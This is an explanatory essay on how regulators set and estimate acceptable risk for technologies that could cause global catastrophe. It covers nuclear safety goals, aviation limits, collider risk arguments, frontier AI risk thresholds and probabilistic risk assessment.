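# Oversight and safety engineering for technologies that could cause global catastrophe

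## Why these technologies are hard to regulate

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, such as tens of millions of deaths. Nuclear weapons were the first technology to pose one, and researchers now also worry about engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and a few other technologies. Governments have long experience with technologies that are dangerous on a smaller scale. They license nuclear reactors, certify airliners, inspect laboratories that handle deadly viruses and make operators pay for the damage they do. But most of these practices developed in industries where people could investigate fatal accidents and learn from them. They may not work for a technology whose first accident could be so destructive that no one has the chance to learn from it.

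### How large a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set the usual scale for a "global catastrophe" in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book they edited in 2008. Under their rule of thumb, as the lawyer Grant Wilson reports it in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, an event that killed 10,000 people would not qualify but one that killed 10 million would. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gives about $10 trillion of damage as the equivalent of the higher figure. Bostrom and Ćirković did not set an exact cut-off between the two death tolls and saw no need for one.

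An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguished such risks from global but endurable disasters, such as the world wars and the 1918 influenza. A collapse from which survivors could never rebuild would count as existential. The boundary is still disputed. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several competing definitions, and the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title (2022) limits the term to extinction.

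The difference between the two kinds of risk matters a great deal to regulators. After a pandemic that killed 50 million people, the survivors could still hold an inquiry and rewrite the rules, but nobody could do so after an existential catastrophe.

The technologies that people usually list are few, and their routes to catastrophe differ:

- Nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with smoke from burning cities, and in one model that the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) cites, an exchange of 4,000 weapons cools the planet by about 8°C and stops people growing food for four to five years.
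- Engineered pathogens could escape a limit on natural diseases, which tend to spread less well if they kill their hosts quickly.
- Advanced AI could do enormous harm if its developers gave a system far more capable than people a badly chosen goal.
- Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, could bring very rapid warming if a war or pandemic suddenly stopped it.
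- Molecular nanotechnology, still hypothetical, could produce tiny self-replicating machines that consume or poison the biosphere.

Biologists have more recently added mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those in known life.

The evidence behind these entries is very uneven. Thousands of nuclear weapons exist, though the climatic effects of using them remain uncertain. The case for the others rests more on argument and suggestive laboratory results. Still, concern about these risks is no longer marginal. In 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement, quoted in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, reported on six threats, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes,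 and found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably continue to rise.

Each of these technologies could cause a catastrophe by accident or by misuse, and the two need different remedies. Better engineering can make accidents rarer but does little to stop someone who intends harm, so regulators must also control who gets the materials and the knowledge. Bostrom thought misuse was the greater danger for nanotechnology, because careful designers could guard against accidents by making their machines depend on a rare feedstock or by keeping them in sealed environments.

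In practice, the risks from accidents and deliberate actions overlap. Rival states deliberately keep large nuclear arsenals on high alert, which creates a constant risk of accidental war. Bostrom also describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made mousepox far deadlier. They then published the work, giving others knowledge they could deliberately use, perhaps on smallpox.

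### Learning from accidents

Ordinary safety regulation improves through failure. After an aircraft crashes, investigators work out which part or procedure failed, and the regulator orders every operator of that aircraft to change it. The next crash usually has some other cause. After several decades, the rules cover most of the ways that aircraft have failed.

Bostrom argues that people's attitudes to risk in general come from this kind of trial and error. His examples include poisonous foods, car accidents, Chernobyl, and Bhopal, the Indian city where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands in 1984. Plenty of people were left to learn from each of these, which would not be true after an existential catastrophe. Bostrom therefore concludes that society must foresee such threats and pay for prevention before one has ever occurred.

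Smaller accidents still happen, as do near misses, which are events that could have become accidents but did not. Regulators can learn something from them, but not much. For example, President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even", but nobody can check that figure against a series of similar crises.

A record without disaster is good evidence of low risk only if it is long enough. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord (2014) apply this reasoning to natural hazards in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, which is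 less than 2 per cent. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. This inference is somewhat weaker than it looks, because only a species that has survived can make it. The record for nuclear weapons is less than a century long and includes the Cuban missile crisis, and the records for engineered pandemics and advanced AI are even shorter.

### Beckstead and Ord's argument

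Beckstead and Ord give four reasons why the usual methods fail for existential risks from new technology, one of which is the size of the stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) goes further, arguing that on many theories of value even a small reduction in such risks is worth an enormous amount. Taken alone, this reasoning could justify almost any restriction on the basis of almost any imagined catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord guard against that by first asking for a baseline of scientific plausibility, though they do not say what that baseline is.

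Engineered viruses are also harder to control than nuclear weapons. Making a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can look for. Engineering a virus takes comparatively modest knowledge and equipment, and Beckstead and Ord expect that small states or even terrorist groups may eventually be able to cause a global disaster.

Speed also makes regulation hard, because a technology may mature before governments notice that they need a policy. A 2014 chapter that raised this concern described AI with general abilities as existing only in very primitive forms, and that description was out of date within a decade.

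The remaining reason given is that trial and error fails, which makes the other three problems worse. A regulator can recover from being slow, or from temporarily losing control of a technology, if society survives the resulting accident.

Beckstead and Ord see four political obstacles that would stop officials from acting even if they accepted all of this. The first is that safety from an existential catastrophe is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits no matter who pays. A country that invests in it bears the full cost but gets only its own share of the benefit, so even a large country that serves its citizens well has reason to spend too little. A single country that refuses to cooperate may also undo the efforts of the rest.

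*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to build AI with general abilities, suggests that the problem is worse than underinvestment. In the model, the winner keeps the prize, but a catastrophe harms everyone. A player who holds back is no safer if a rival deploys anyway, so the shared loss drops out of the comparison and rational players rush ahead, even when the gamble is a bad one. Greater danger widens the range of conditions under which they deploy against the common interest, rather than deterring them. This result depends on most of the prize going to the winner, and sharing the prize reduces the incentive to race.

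The second obstacle is that any preparation for an unprecedented disaster is speculative, which makes agreement hard to reach. The third is that regulation imposes noticeable costs on a few firms and agencies, while its benefit, a disaster that does not happen, is spread thinly over everybody. The firms therefore have a strong incentive to argue their case. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from American states, found something like this pattern. Industry had disproportionate weight in the committees, and the reports hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. The committees mostly discussed harms to individuals, such as biased decisions, so the study is only indirect evidence about regulating catastrophic risks.

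Finally, many of the people who would benefit from prevention are not yet born and cannot vote. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) writes that politicians may therefore be tempted to delay without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future.

### Precaution against cost-benefit analysis

Even a government that faced none of these obstacles would have to decide how much safety to require and how much technology to give up for it. Two competing rules dominate the debate over that decision.

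The precautionary principle allows or requires action before anyone has proved the harm. Its mild form is hard to dispute. In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes a much stronger version, written by a group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The European Union's treaty makes the principle a basis of environmental policy, and Wilson would build a treaty on emerging technologies around it.

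The United States prefers cost-benefit analysis. Presidents had required it for major regulations for over twenty years when Sunstein (2005) compared the two rules in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. An agency estimates what a regulation would cost and how many deaths, illnesses and other harms it would prevent, then assigns those harms a monetary value. If workers typically accept $600 a year in extra wages for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the agency values a statistical life at $6 million. It also discounts future benefits. In its strictest form, the rule permits a regulation only if the benefits exceed the costs.

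Discounting can greatly reduce the weight given to future harms. At 7 per cent a year, the rate American agencies had long used, a thousand deaths a century from now count for about as much as one death today. People not yet born, who also have no vote, therefore count for very little in the calculation. Analysts can choose a lower rate, or none, so the fault lies more in how the rule is applied than in the rule itself.

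The best objection to precaution is that it can forbid a useful technology based on a guess. Sunstein goes further, arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids precautions too, because they also carry risks. Banning the insecticide DDT protects birds but, in poor countries, removes what appeared to be the most effective tool against malaria. Halting risky biotechnology might likewise prevent the development of vaccines that would have stopped a pandemic.

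Sunstein concedes in a footnote that the objection loses force against a threat of extinction, because the alternative is unlikely to carry an equally bad risk. That seems right for a particle collider but is less clear for solar geoengineering. The Global Priorities Project finds a possible existential danger both in using the technology and in the extreme warming it might prevent.

The main complaint against cost-benefit analysis is that it needs probabilities nobody has. The judge and economist Richard Posner tried it on a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State, which had a remote theoretical chance of destroying the Earth. He put that chance at 1 in 10 million, a number he called arbitrary, and the loss of humanity at $600 trillion. This gave the project a net cost of $100 million, so he concluded that it should not go ahead. A probability ten times lower would have reversed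 his conclusion. The exercise shows that the decision depends on the probability of disaster, but it cannot supply that probability. Posner gave up on assigning a probability to abrupt global warming.

Sunstein proposes that regulators choose a decision rule according to what they know. Where they can estimate probabilities, they should weigh costs and benefits. Where they cannot, and the worst case is catastrophic, they might do better to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, maximin would require the world to halve its living standards to remove a danger of unknown likelihood. Sunstein is reluctant to go that far without evidence that the probability is not too low, so regulators would still need some information about the probability they cannot estimate.

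*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) makes a more modest recommendation, which is to pay something now for the option of preventing a harm later when that harm would be irreversible and its likelihood is unknown. This is probably the most usable of these proposals, provided that there is enough warning to use the option.

In day-to-day work regulators rely on more concrete practices. Each has a field that shows it best:

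- numerical limits on risk: nuclear power
- estimates of how often accidents will happen: nuclear power again
- engineering that contains failures: nuclear weapons design
- approval before use: aviation
- inspection and accident reporting: aviation and nuclear power
- review of dangerous research: work on pathogens
- moratoria, or halts to an activity: genetic engineering
- liability and compulsory insurance: nuclear power
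- treaties with international inspection: nuclear and chemical weapons

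## Numerical limits on acceptable risk

A risk limit is the maximum probability of harm, or the maximum expected harm, that a regulator will allow from an activity. Regulators have used such limits longest for nuclear power. At first, American law required only "adequate protection" of the public from reactors, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. Engineers designed plants to withstand a pessimistic accident without estimating how likely it was. They had no method for estimating the overall risk until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

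In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested that the acceptable frequency of a reactor accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it released. In 1976, the expert committee that advises the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a limit of one per million reactor-years for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be, and the NRC did so seven years later.

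### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC's policy of August 1986 has two general goals. Nuclear plants should bring individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health", and their risk to society should be no worse than that of rival ways of generating electricity. To make these goals measurable, the commissioners decided that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to either a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death or the existing risk of fatal cancer.

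The commissioners chose the 0.1 per cent figure by judgement. They thought it low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern, but said that a slightly higher figure would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry had wanted 1 per cent.

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, shows how the NRC gets from these percentages to yearly risks:

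- **Accidental death:** about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so 0.1 per cent of that is 5 in 10 million a year. This applies to the average person within a mile of the plant.
- **Fatal cancer:** about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer each year, so 0.1 per cent of that is 2 in a million a year. This applies to people within 10 miles.

Checking a plant directly against these figures is laborious, because analysts must follow each accident through the weather, the evacuation and the doses that people receive. The NRC therefore also uses limits on two events inside the plant. One is core damage. The other is a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before the people nearby can leave. The conversion is a division:

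allowed frequency of the event = allowed risk to one person ÷ chance that the event kills that person

NRC staff took the chances of death from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia. In their worst case, an early release had about a 3 in 100 chance of killing a given person nearby. Dividing 5 in 10 million by 0.03 gives about one such release in 60,000 reactor-years, which the staff tightened to 1 in 100,000. For core damage, they assumed that the containment building would always fail and that the release would then give a neighbour a 4 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer. Dividing 2 in a million by 0.004 gives 1 in 2,000 reactor-years. The staff tightened this to 1 in 10,000, which is the limit on core damage frequency, the estimated number of times a year that a reactor's fuel would be severely damaged.

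The history of these limits is less orderly than their derivation. The advisory committee proposed the figure of 1 in 10,000 in 1980, and the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed it in 1981. The trade group chose it so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen about once every several decades across the expected number of reactors. The commissioners left the figure out of the 1986 policy, then endorsed it as a benchmark in 1990. The early release limit followed in 1997.

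The trade group's reasoning matters for any technology whose worst case is more severe than a reactor's. If 400 reactors were each exactly at the limit, one would suffer core damage every 25 years on average. A society can accept that only if it expects to survive each accident and repair the weaknesses that caused it.

The limits are conservative for any one person living near a plant. The release on which the core damage limit is based accounts for only 0.2 per cent of the cancer risk from accidents at Surry. The early-death risks that White tabulates for the plant add up to about 1.6 in 100 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of what the goal allows. Another plant might have a smaller margin, since these calculations all use data from one site.

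Tying the goal to other risks also means it can loosen as those risks grow. Between 2016 and 2022, the American accidental death rate rose from 5 to 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC updated its baseline mechanically, it could allow reactors to become more dangerous because more people were dying of overdoses. White doubts that overdoses belong in the baseline.

The goals leave out some important harms. When the commissioners issued a trial version in 1983, they excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because they saw no basis for measuring those risks. The same omission would be much more serious in goals for engineered pathogens, which someone might release on purpose. The commissioners also set no limit on land contamination. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, they considered a policy on property damage but chose to update their guidance on cost-benefit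 analysis instead.

The goals have never been binding. In 1990 the commissioners judged that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. NRC staff use the numbers mainly to judge new rules and proposed changes to plants. For example, the owner of a plant above the core damage limit should propose only changes that reduce the frequency of core damage or leave it unchanged.

The agency's staff recently drafted a licensing rule for new reactors, known as Part 53, that would have made the health goals compulsory for the first time, but the commissioners rejected that requirement. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the final rule is an optional route to a licence. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for lacking a clear definition of "safe enough". In August 2026 the agency was still asking for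 comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), its draft guide to the risk measures and targets that staff would accept.

### Limits in other fields

Aviation authorities use a different unit, the probability per flight hour of each type of failure that could destroy an airliner. They started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these accidents came from faults in aircraft systems, so they set a target of one per 10 million hours for all such faults combined. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target among them, which limits each to one per billion flight hours.

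In 1968, American officials set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, which designers meet largely by keeping firing signals away from the detonators. A European Science Foundation panel recommended in 2012 that the chance of an unsterilised particle escaping from rock brought back from Mars should be below one in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risk into three bands. It normally considers an activity unacceptable if the risk is above the upper limit, and seldom asks for further reductions if the risk is below the lower one. Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

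| Activity | Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactors | Early death of an average neighbour in an accident | 5 in 10 million | per year |
| US nuclear reactors | Fatal cancer in an average neighbour | 2 in a million | per year |
| US nuclear reactors | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | per reactor-year |
| US nuclear reactors | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | per reactor-year |
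| Airliners | Any one catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion | per flight hour |
| US nuclear weapons, normal conditions | Accidental nuclear detonation | 1 in a billion | per weapon lifetime |
| US nuclear weapons, in a fire or crash | Accidental nuclear detonation | 1 in a million | per accident |
| Returned Mars samples | Escape of an unsterilised particle | 1 in a million | per mission |
| British industry, workers | Death of an individual, upper limit | 1 in 1,000 | per year |
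| British industry, public | Death of an individual, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | per year |
| British industry, everyone | Death of an individual, broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | per year |
| British industry | One accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | per year |

The units can make a limit look stricter than it is. Suppose an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly as likely as the limit allows. Its chance of having one of these failures is about 1 in 3,300 a year, which is higher than the limit for core damage in a reactor.

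Only the last row depends on how many people one accident would kill. In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed similar limits on total deaths, which would count an accident that killed 1,000 people at once as equivalent to about 4,000 separate deaths. But the numerical goals that the commissioners adopted do not vary with the number of people living near a plant.

### From one neighbour to everyone

A limit on each person's risk is inadequate when one accident could kill everybody. If a technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing human extinction, it raises each person's yearly risk of death by only one in a million, which would count as broadly acceptable in Britain. But among 8.2 billion people, that is about 8,200 expected deaths a year. Over a century, the chance of extinction is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100, or about 1 in 10,000.

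To keep expected deaths below one a year, the yearly chance of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 8 billion. Britain's limit on large accidents is a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of killing 50 people, which amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Applying that expected toll to extinction would give a stricter limit of 1 in 820 billion a year.

These allowances cover a whole technology, so regulators would have to divide them among everyone who uses it. If a hundred laboratories equally shared the allowance of one expected death a year, each could have at most a 1 in 820 billion chance a year of causing extinction. The NRC's advisers supported a similar rule for reactors, under which no single issue should account for more than about a tenth of the risk a goal allows.

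### Colliders and future generations

The physicist Adrian Kent made this argument about the Brookhaven accelerator, which Posner also assessed. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two teams also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. One team relied on the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for 4.5 billion years, and the other on how often astronomers see stars explode.

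The team that studied exploding stars put the chance of disaster over the accelerator's ten-year life below 1 in 50 million, and called this a safe bound. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. The other team's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, gives at most 60,000 expected deaths. That team had written in an earlier draft that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the phrase after Kent objected.

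Kent noted that these are upper bounds and that the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. Kent thought that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His reaction is understandable, since most people ignore a personal risk of 1 in 50 million, but that is no reason to ignore the same risk when it applies to six billion people.

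For a stricter standard, Kent used Britain's rules on radioactive waste, which limited the risk of some events that might kill about five people to one in a million a year. Scaling this limit to the world's population gives about 1 in 10^15 a year for an event that would kill everyone.

Kent then counts the people who would never be born, which makes the calculation much more controversial. If ten billion people live at any one time, each for a century, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives. That is ten million times the number alive at once, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 1 in 10^22 a year. Kent saw no good reason to value an unknown person alive today above an unknown person in the future, and British radiation policy already included a promise of at least equal protection for future people.

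One objection is that people who never exist cannot lose anything. Kent replied that both they and the living, who would be deprived of successors, suffer a loss, but conceded that both ideas raise difficulties. Kent also asked whether everyone dying would be far worse than almost everyone dying. Someone who answers no has little reason to accept the extra factor of ten million.

People who count future lives get very different answers depending on whether they discount them. In Kent's example, 100 million new lives begin each year. At a discount rate of only 1 per cent, all those future lives together count for ten billion, about as many as are alive at any one time, so the factor of ten million shrinks to two.

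The most serious of the other objections Kent considered is that the calculation ignores benefits. If a technology saved a million lives a year, then counting only people now alive, it would break even at an extinction risk of about 1 in 8,200 a year, or more than 1 per cent a century. Few people would accept that trade, which suggests that most give some weight to humanity's future. Kent granted that benefits might justify a looser limit for the collider, but pointed out that its defenders had made a different claim, that the risk was negligible.

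Some physicists preferred to compare the risk with natural ones. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity with extinction hits the Earth perhaps once every 100 million to a billion years, and on this view an artificial risk smaller than that is acceptable. Kent disagreed, because an unavoidable danger does not normally excuse adding an avoidable one. For example, an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

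Officials may also adopt a number that no analysis supports. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no such estimate in the scientists' analysis. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up.

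### Thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways to decide when such a model is too dangerous. A capability threshold is something the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits harm directly. For example, a developer might promise that its model will not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

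Koessler and colleagues preferred risk thresholds to capability thresholds in principle but thought them harder to apply reliably. They recommended that companies use a risk threshold to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on these in day-to-day decisions. They also thought regulators were ultimately better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

This resembles the NRC's method, which first sets a limit on deaths and then derives a more practical limit on core damage. AI developers have mostly adopted only the more practical kind of limit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports that capability thresholds had become the most common kind of threshold for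 biological risks by May 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) says Anthropic's policy used thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for AI that can do AI research by itself. The company acknowledged that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines its weapons thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 went a little further by quantifying severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it did not set an acceptable probability for such harm.

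Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, define measurable tiers of risk based on what their models can do. They may add estimates of probability, but each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. These thresholds are lists of dangerous capabilities, sometimes with a stated amount of harm, and none of them limits the probability of catastrophe.

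Many AI developers set vague limits on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored every developer below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Developers often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable criteria for them.

AI developers have not settled on a baseline for judging a model's risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes one approach that measures risk against a fixed date in the past and another that counts only the risk a new model adds. The second becomes easier to satisfy as AI improves. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, every model can pass while the total risk keeps growing.

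A probability limit for AI would also need an estimate, like the Surry figures, of how often a model with a given capability would lead to catastrophe. Developers can test whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. To turn the result into a yearly risk, they would have to estimate how many people would try to use that advice, how many would succeed and how far the disease would spread.

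## Estimating the chance of an accident that has never happened

Checking an activity against a risk limit requires estimating its risk. Where accidents are common, analysts can count them. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for that, so engineers start with smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as pumps that do not start and valves that stick. They then combine the probabilities of the failures that lead to a severe accident to estimate how often one would occur, a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

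### From failed pumps to core damage

Analysts first list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power, and estimate how often each happens. For each event they draw an event tree, a diagram that branches at every safeguard according to whether it works. Some paths end with the reactor safely shut down, and others with damaged fuel.

The probability at each branch comes from a fault tree, which traces the failure of a safeguard back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If any one of several unlikely faults would stop a pump, analysts add the probabilities of those faults. If a safeguard fails only when two pumps both fail, analysts multiply the pumps' failure probabilities, provided the failures are independent. The frequency of a path is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probabilities along it. Adding the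 frequencies of all the paths that end in damaged fuel gives the core damage frequency.

Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But two pumps of the same model may have the same manufacturing flaw, and one flood may drown both. This is a common-cause failure, one event or flaw that disables several safeguards at once. If 5 per cent of each pump's failures are of this kind, the chance that both fail is:

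0.05 × 1/1,000 + (0.95 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/20,000

That is about fifty times the figure for independent pumps. A third pump of the same model would hardly help if the shared flaw disabled it too. The chance of losing all three would still be about 1 in 20,000, but an analyst who assumed independence would estimate 1 in a billion.

A very simple assessment of an imaginary plant might look like this, if its two diesel generators are as reliable as its pumps:

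| Initiating event | How often | What must then fail | Chance of that | Core damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pipe break | once in 100 years | both pumps | 1 in 20,000 | once in 2 million years |
| Loss of grid power | once in 20 years | both generators, then efforts to restore the grid in time | 1 in 200,000 | once in 4 million years |
| Either | | | | about once in 1.3 million years |

A real assessment has so many paths that analysts discard the least likely ones. Its total also leaves out any initiating event that nobody thought of.

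### The Reactor Safety Study

American officials turned to this method after a scandal. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), a history by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, describes small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 that suggested emergency cooling systems might not work properly. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to keep the results from Congress and the public. When the news came out, Senator John Pastore asked for a numerical estimate of how safe reactors were.

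The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first probabilistic risk assessment of reactors. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, and his team found that small coolant leaks and ordinary plant disturbances contributed most to the risk of core damage.

In 1978, the Lewis Committee, an expert group, reviewed the study for the NRC. Its members praised the method but thought that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They blamed poor data, faulty statistics and the team's inability to quantify common-cause failures. The commissioners then told their staff not to use the results uncritically.

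The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 restored the method's reputation, because the accident followed the kind of sequence that the study had ranked among the main dangers. Two official inquiries recommended that the NRC use such assessments more. The accident was good evidence that fault trees and event trees can find a plant's weak points, but much weaker evidence about the study's estimates of how often accidents would happen, since one accident cannot confirm a rate.

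NRC staff acknowledged this problem in a 1984 review of the method. They put the uncertainty in core damage estimates at about a factor of 10 for failures that begin inside the plant, and a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction for fires, floods and earthquakes. Data were scarcest for the most reliable systems, because they hardly ever failed. In 1990, the NRC published new assessments of five plants, which put the chance of a core melt between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year.

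### Predicted and actual accidents

The world's nuclear reactors have run long enough to roughly check predicted accident rates. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) counted three accidents with core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The count is five if Fukushima's three damaged reactors are counted separately. This gives one event every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. Most assessments predicted one every 10,000 to 100,000, so even the most pessimistic figure implied only about one event over the same period. The gap was larger for major releases of radioactive material, with 0.1 predicted and two to four observed.

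Sornette and colleagues warned that such small numbers are unreliable. If the expected number of core damage accidents were one, three or more would still happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Bad luck is a much less convincing explanation for the releases, because if the expected number were 0.1, two or more would happen only about once in 200 times.

Much of this gap between predicted and observed accidents is due to Chernobyl, whose Soviet-designed reactor was very different from the light-water reactors to which the predictions applied. Excluding it leaves two core damage accidents and one major release. If the expected number of major releases were 0.1, the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent. The record therefore suggests that the assessments were too optimistic, but it does not establish by how much.

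*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) sets out a broader reply from specialists in the method. Many assessments cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant, so nobody should expect them to match the total number of accidents. Every reactor is different, and the industry changes its plants after each accident. Three Mile Island, for example, led to full-scale control room simulators and an assessment for each plant. On this view, the worldwide accident record describes a mix of plants that no longer exist in the same form.

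These points are fair, but they weaken the case for the estimates as well as the case against them. An estimate that leaves out earthquakes does not measure a plant's total risk, and if past accidents are poor evidence about present plants, so are past years without accidents. Wheatley and colleagues add that insurers find stable patterns even though their customers also learn from losses.

Sornette and colleagues found that nuclear incidents became about 70 per cent rarer after Chernobyl, but those that did occur were just as likely to become very expensive. In the larger database that Wheatley and colleagues compiled, Fukushima caused nearly 60 per cent of the damage from all 174 accidents since 1946. An analyst who added up the industry's losses in 2010 would therefore have found less than half the total reached a year later.

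Japanese utilities now report much lower risks, with core damage frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year, according to *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026). For earthquakes and tsunamis alone, the figures run from 1 in 10 million down to 1 in 10 billion, or once in about twice the age of the Earth. Japan tightened its rules considerably after Fukushima, so part of the improvement is probably real. But the regulator usually comments only generally on the utilities' assessments and does not verify them independently. Zheng and colleagues fear that a target every plant already meets would encourage a new "safety myth", while a much stricter one would tempt utilities to adjust their models until they passed.

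Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, make a more fundamental criticism. Core damage frequency is the rate of initiating events multiplied by the fraction that get past the safeguards. Analysts usually assume that this fraction equals the share of time that the safeguards are out of order. That is correct only if initiating events are no more likely when the safeguards are out of order than when they are working.

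Suppose the safeguards are out of order 1 per cent of the time. Initiating events happen once a century when the safeguards are working and once a decade when they are not, perhaps because a maintenance crew has disturbed other equipment. The true rate of core damage is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. The usual method multiplies the average rate of initiating events, 0.0109 a year, by 0.01, which gives once in about 9,200 years.

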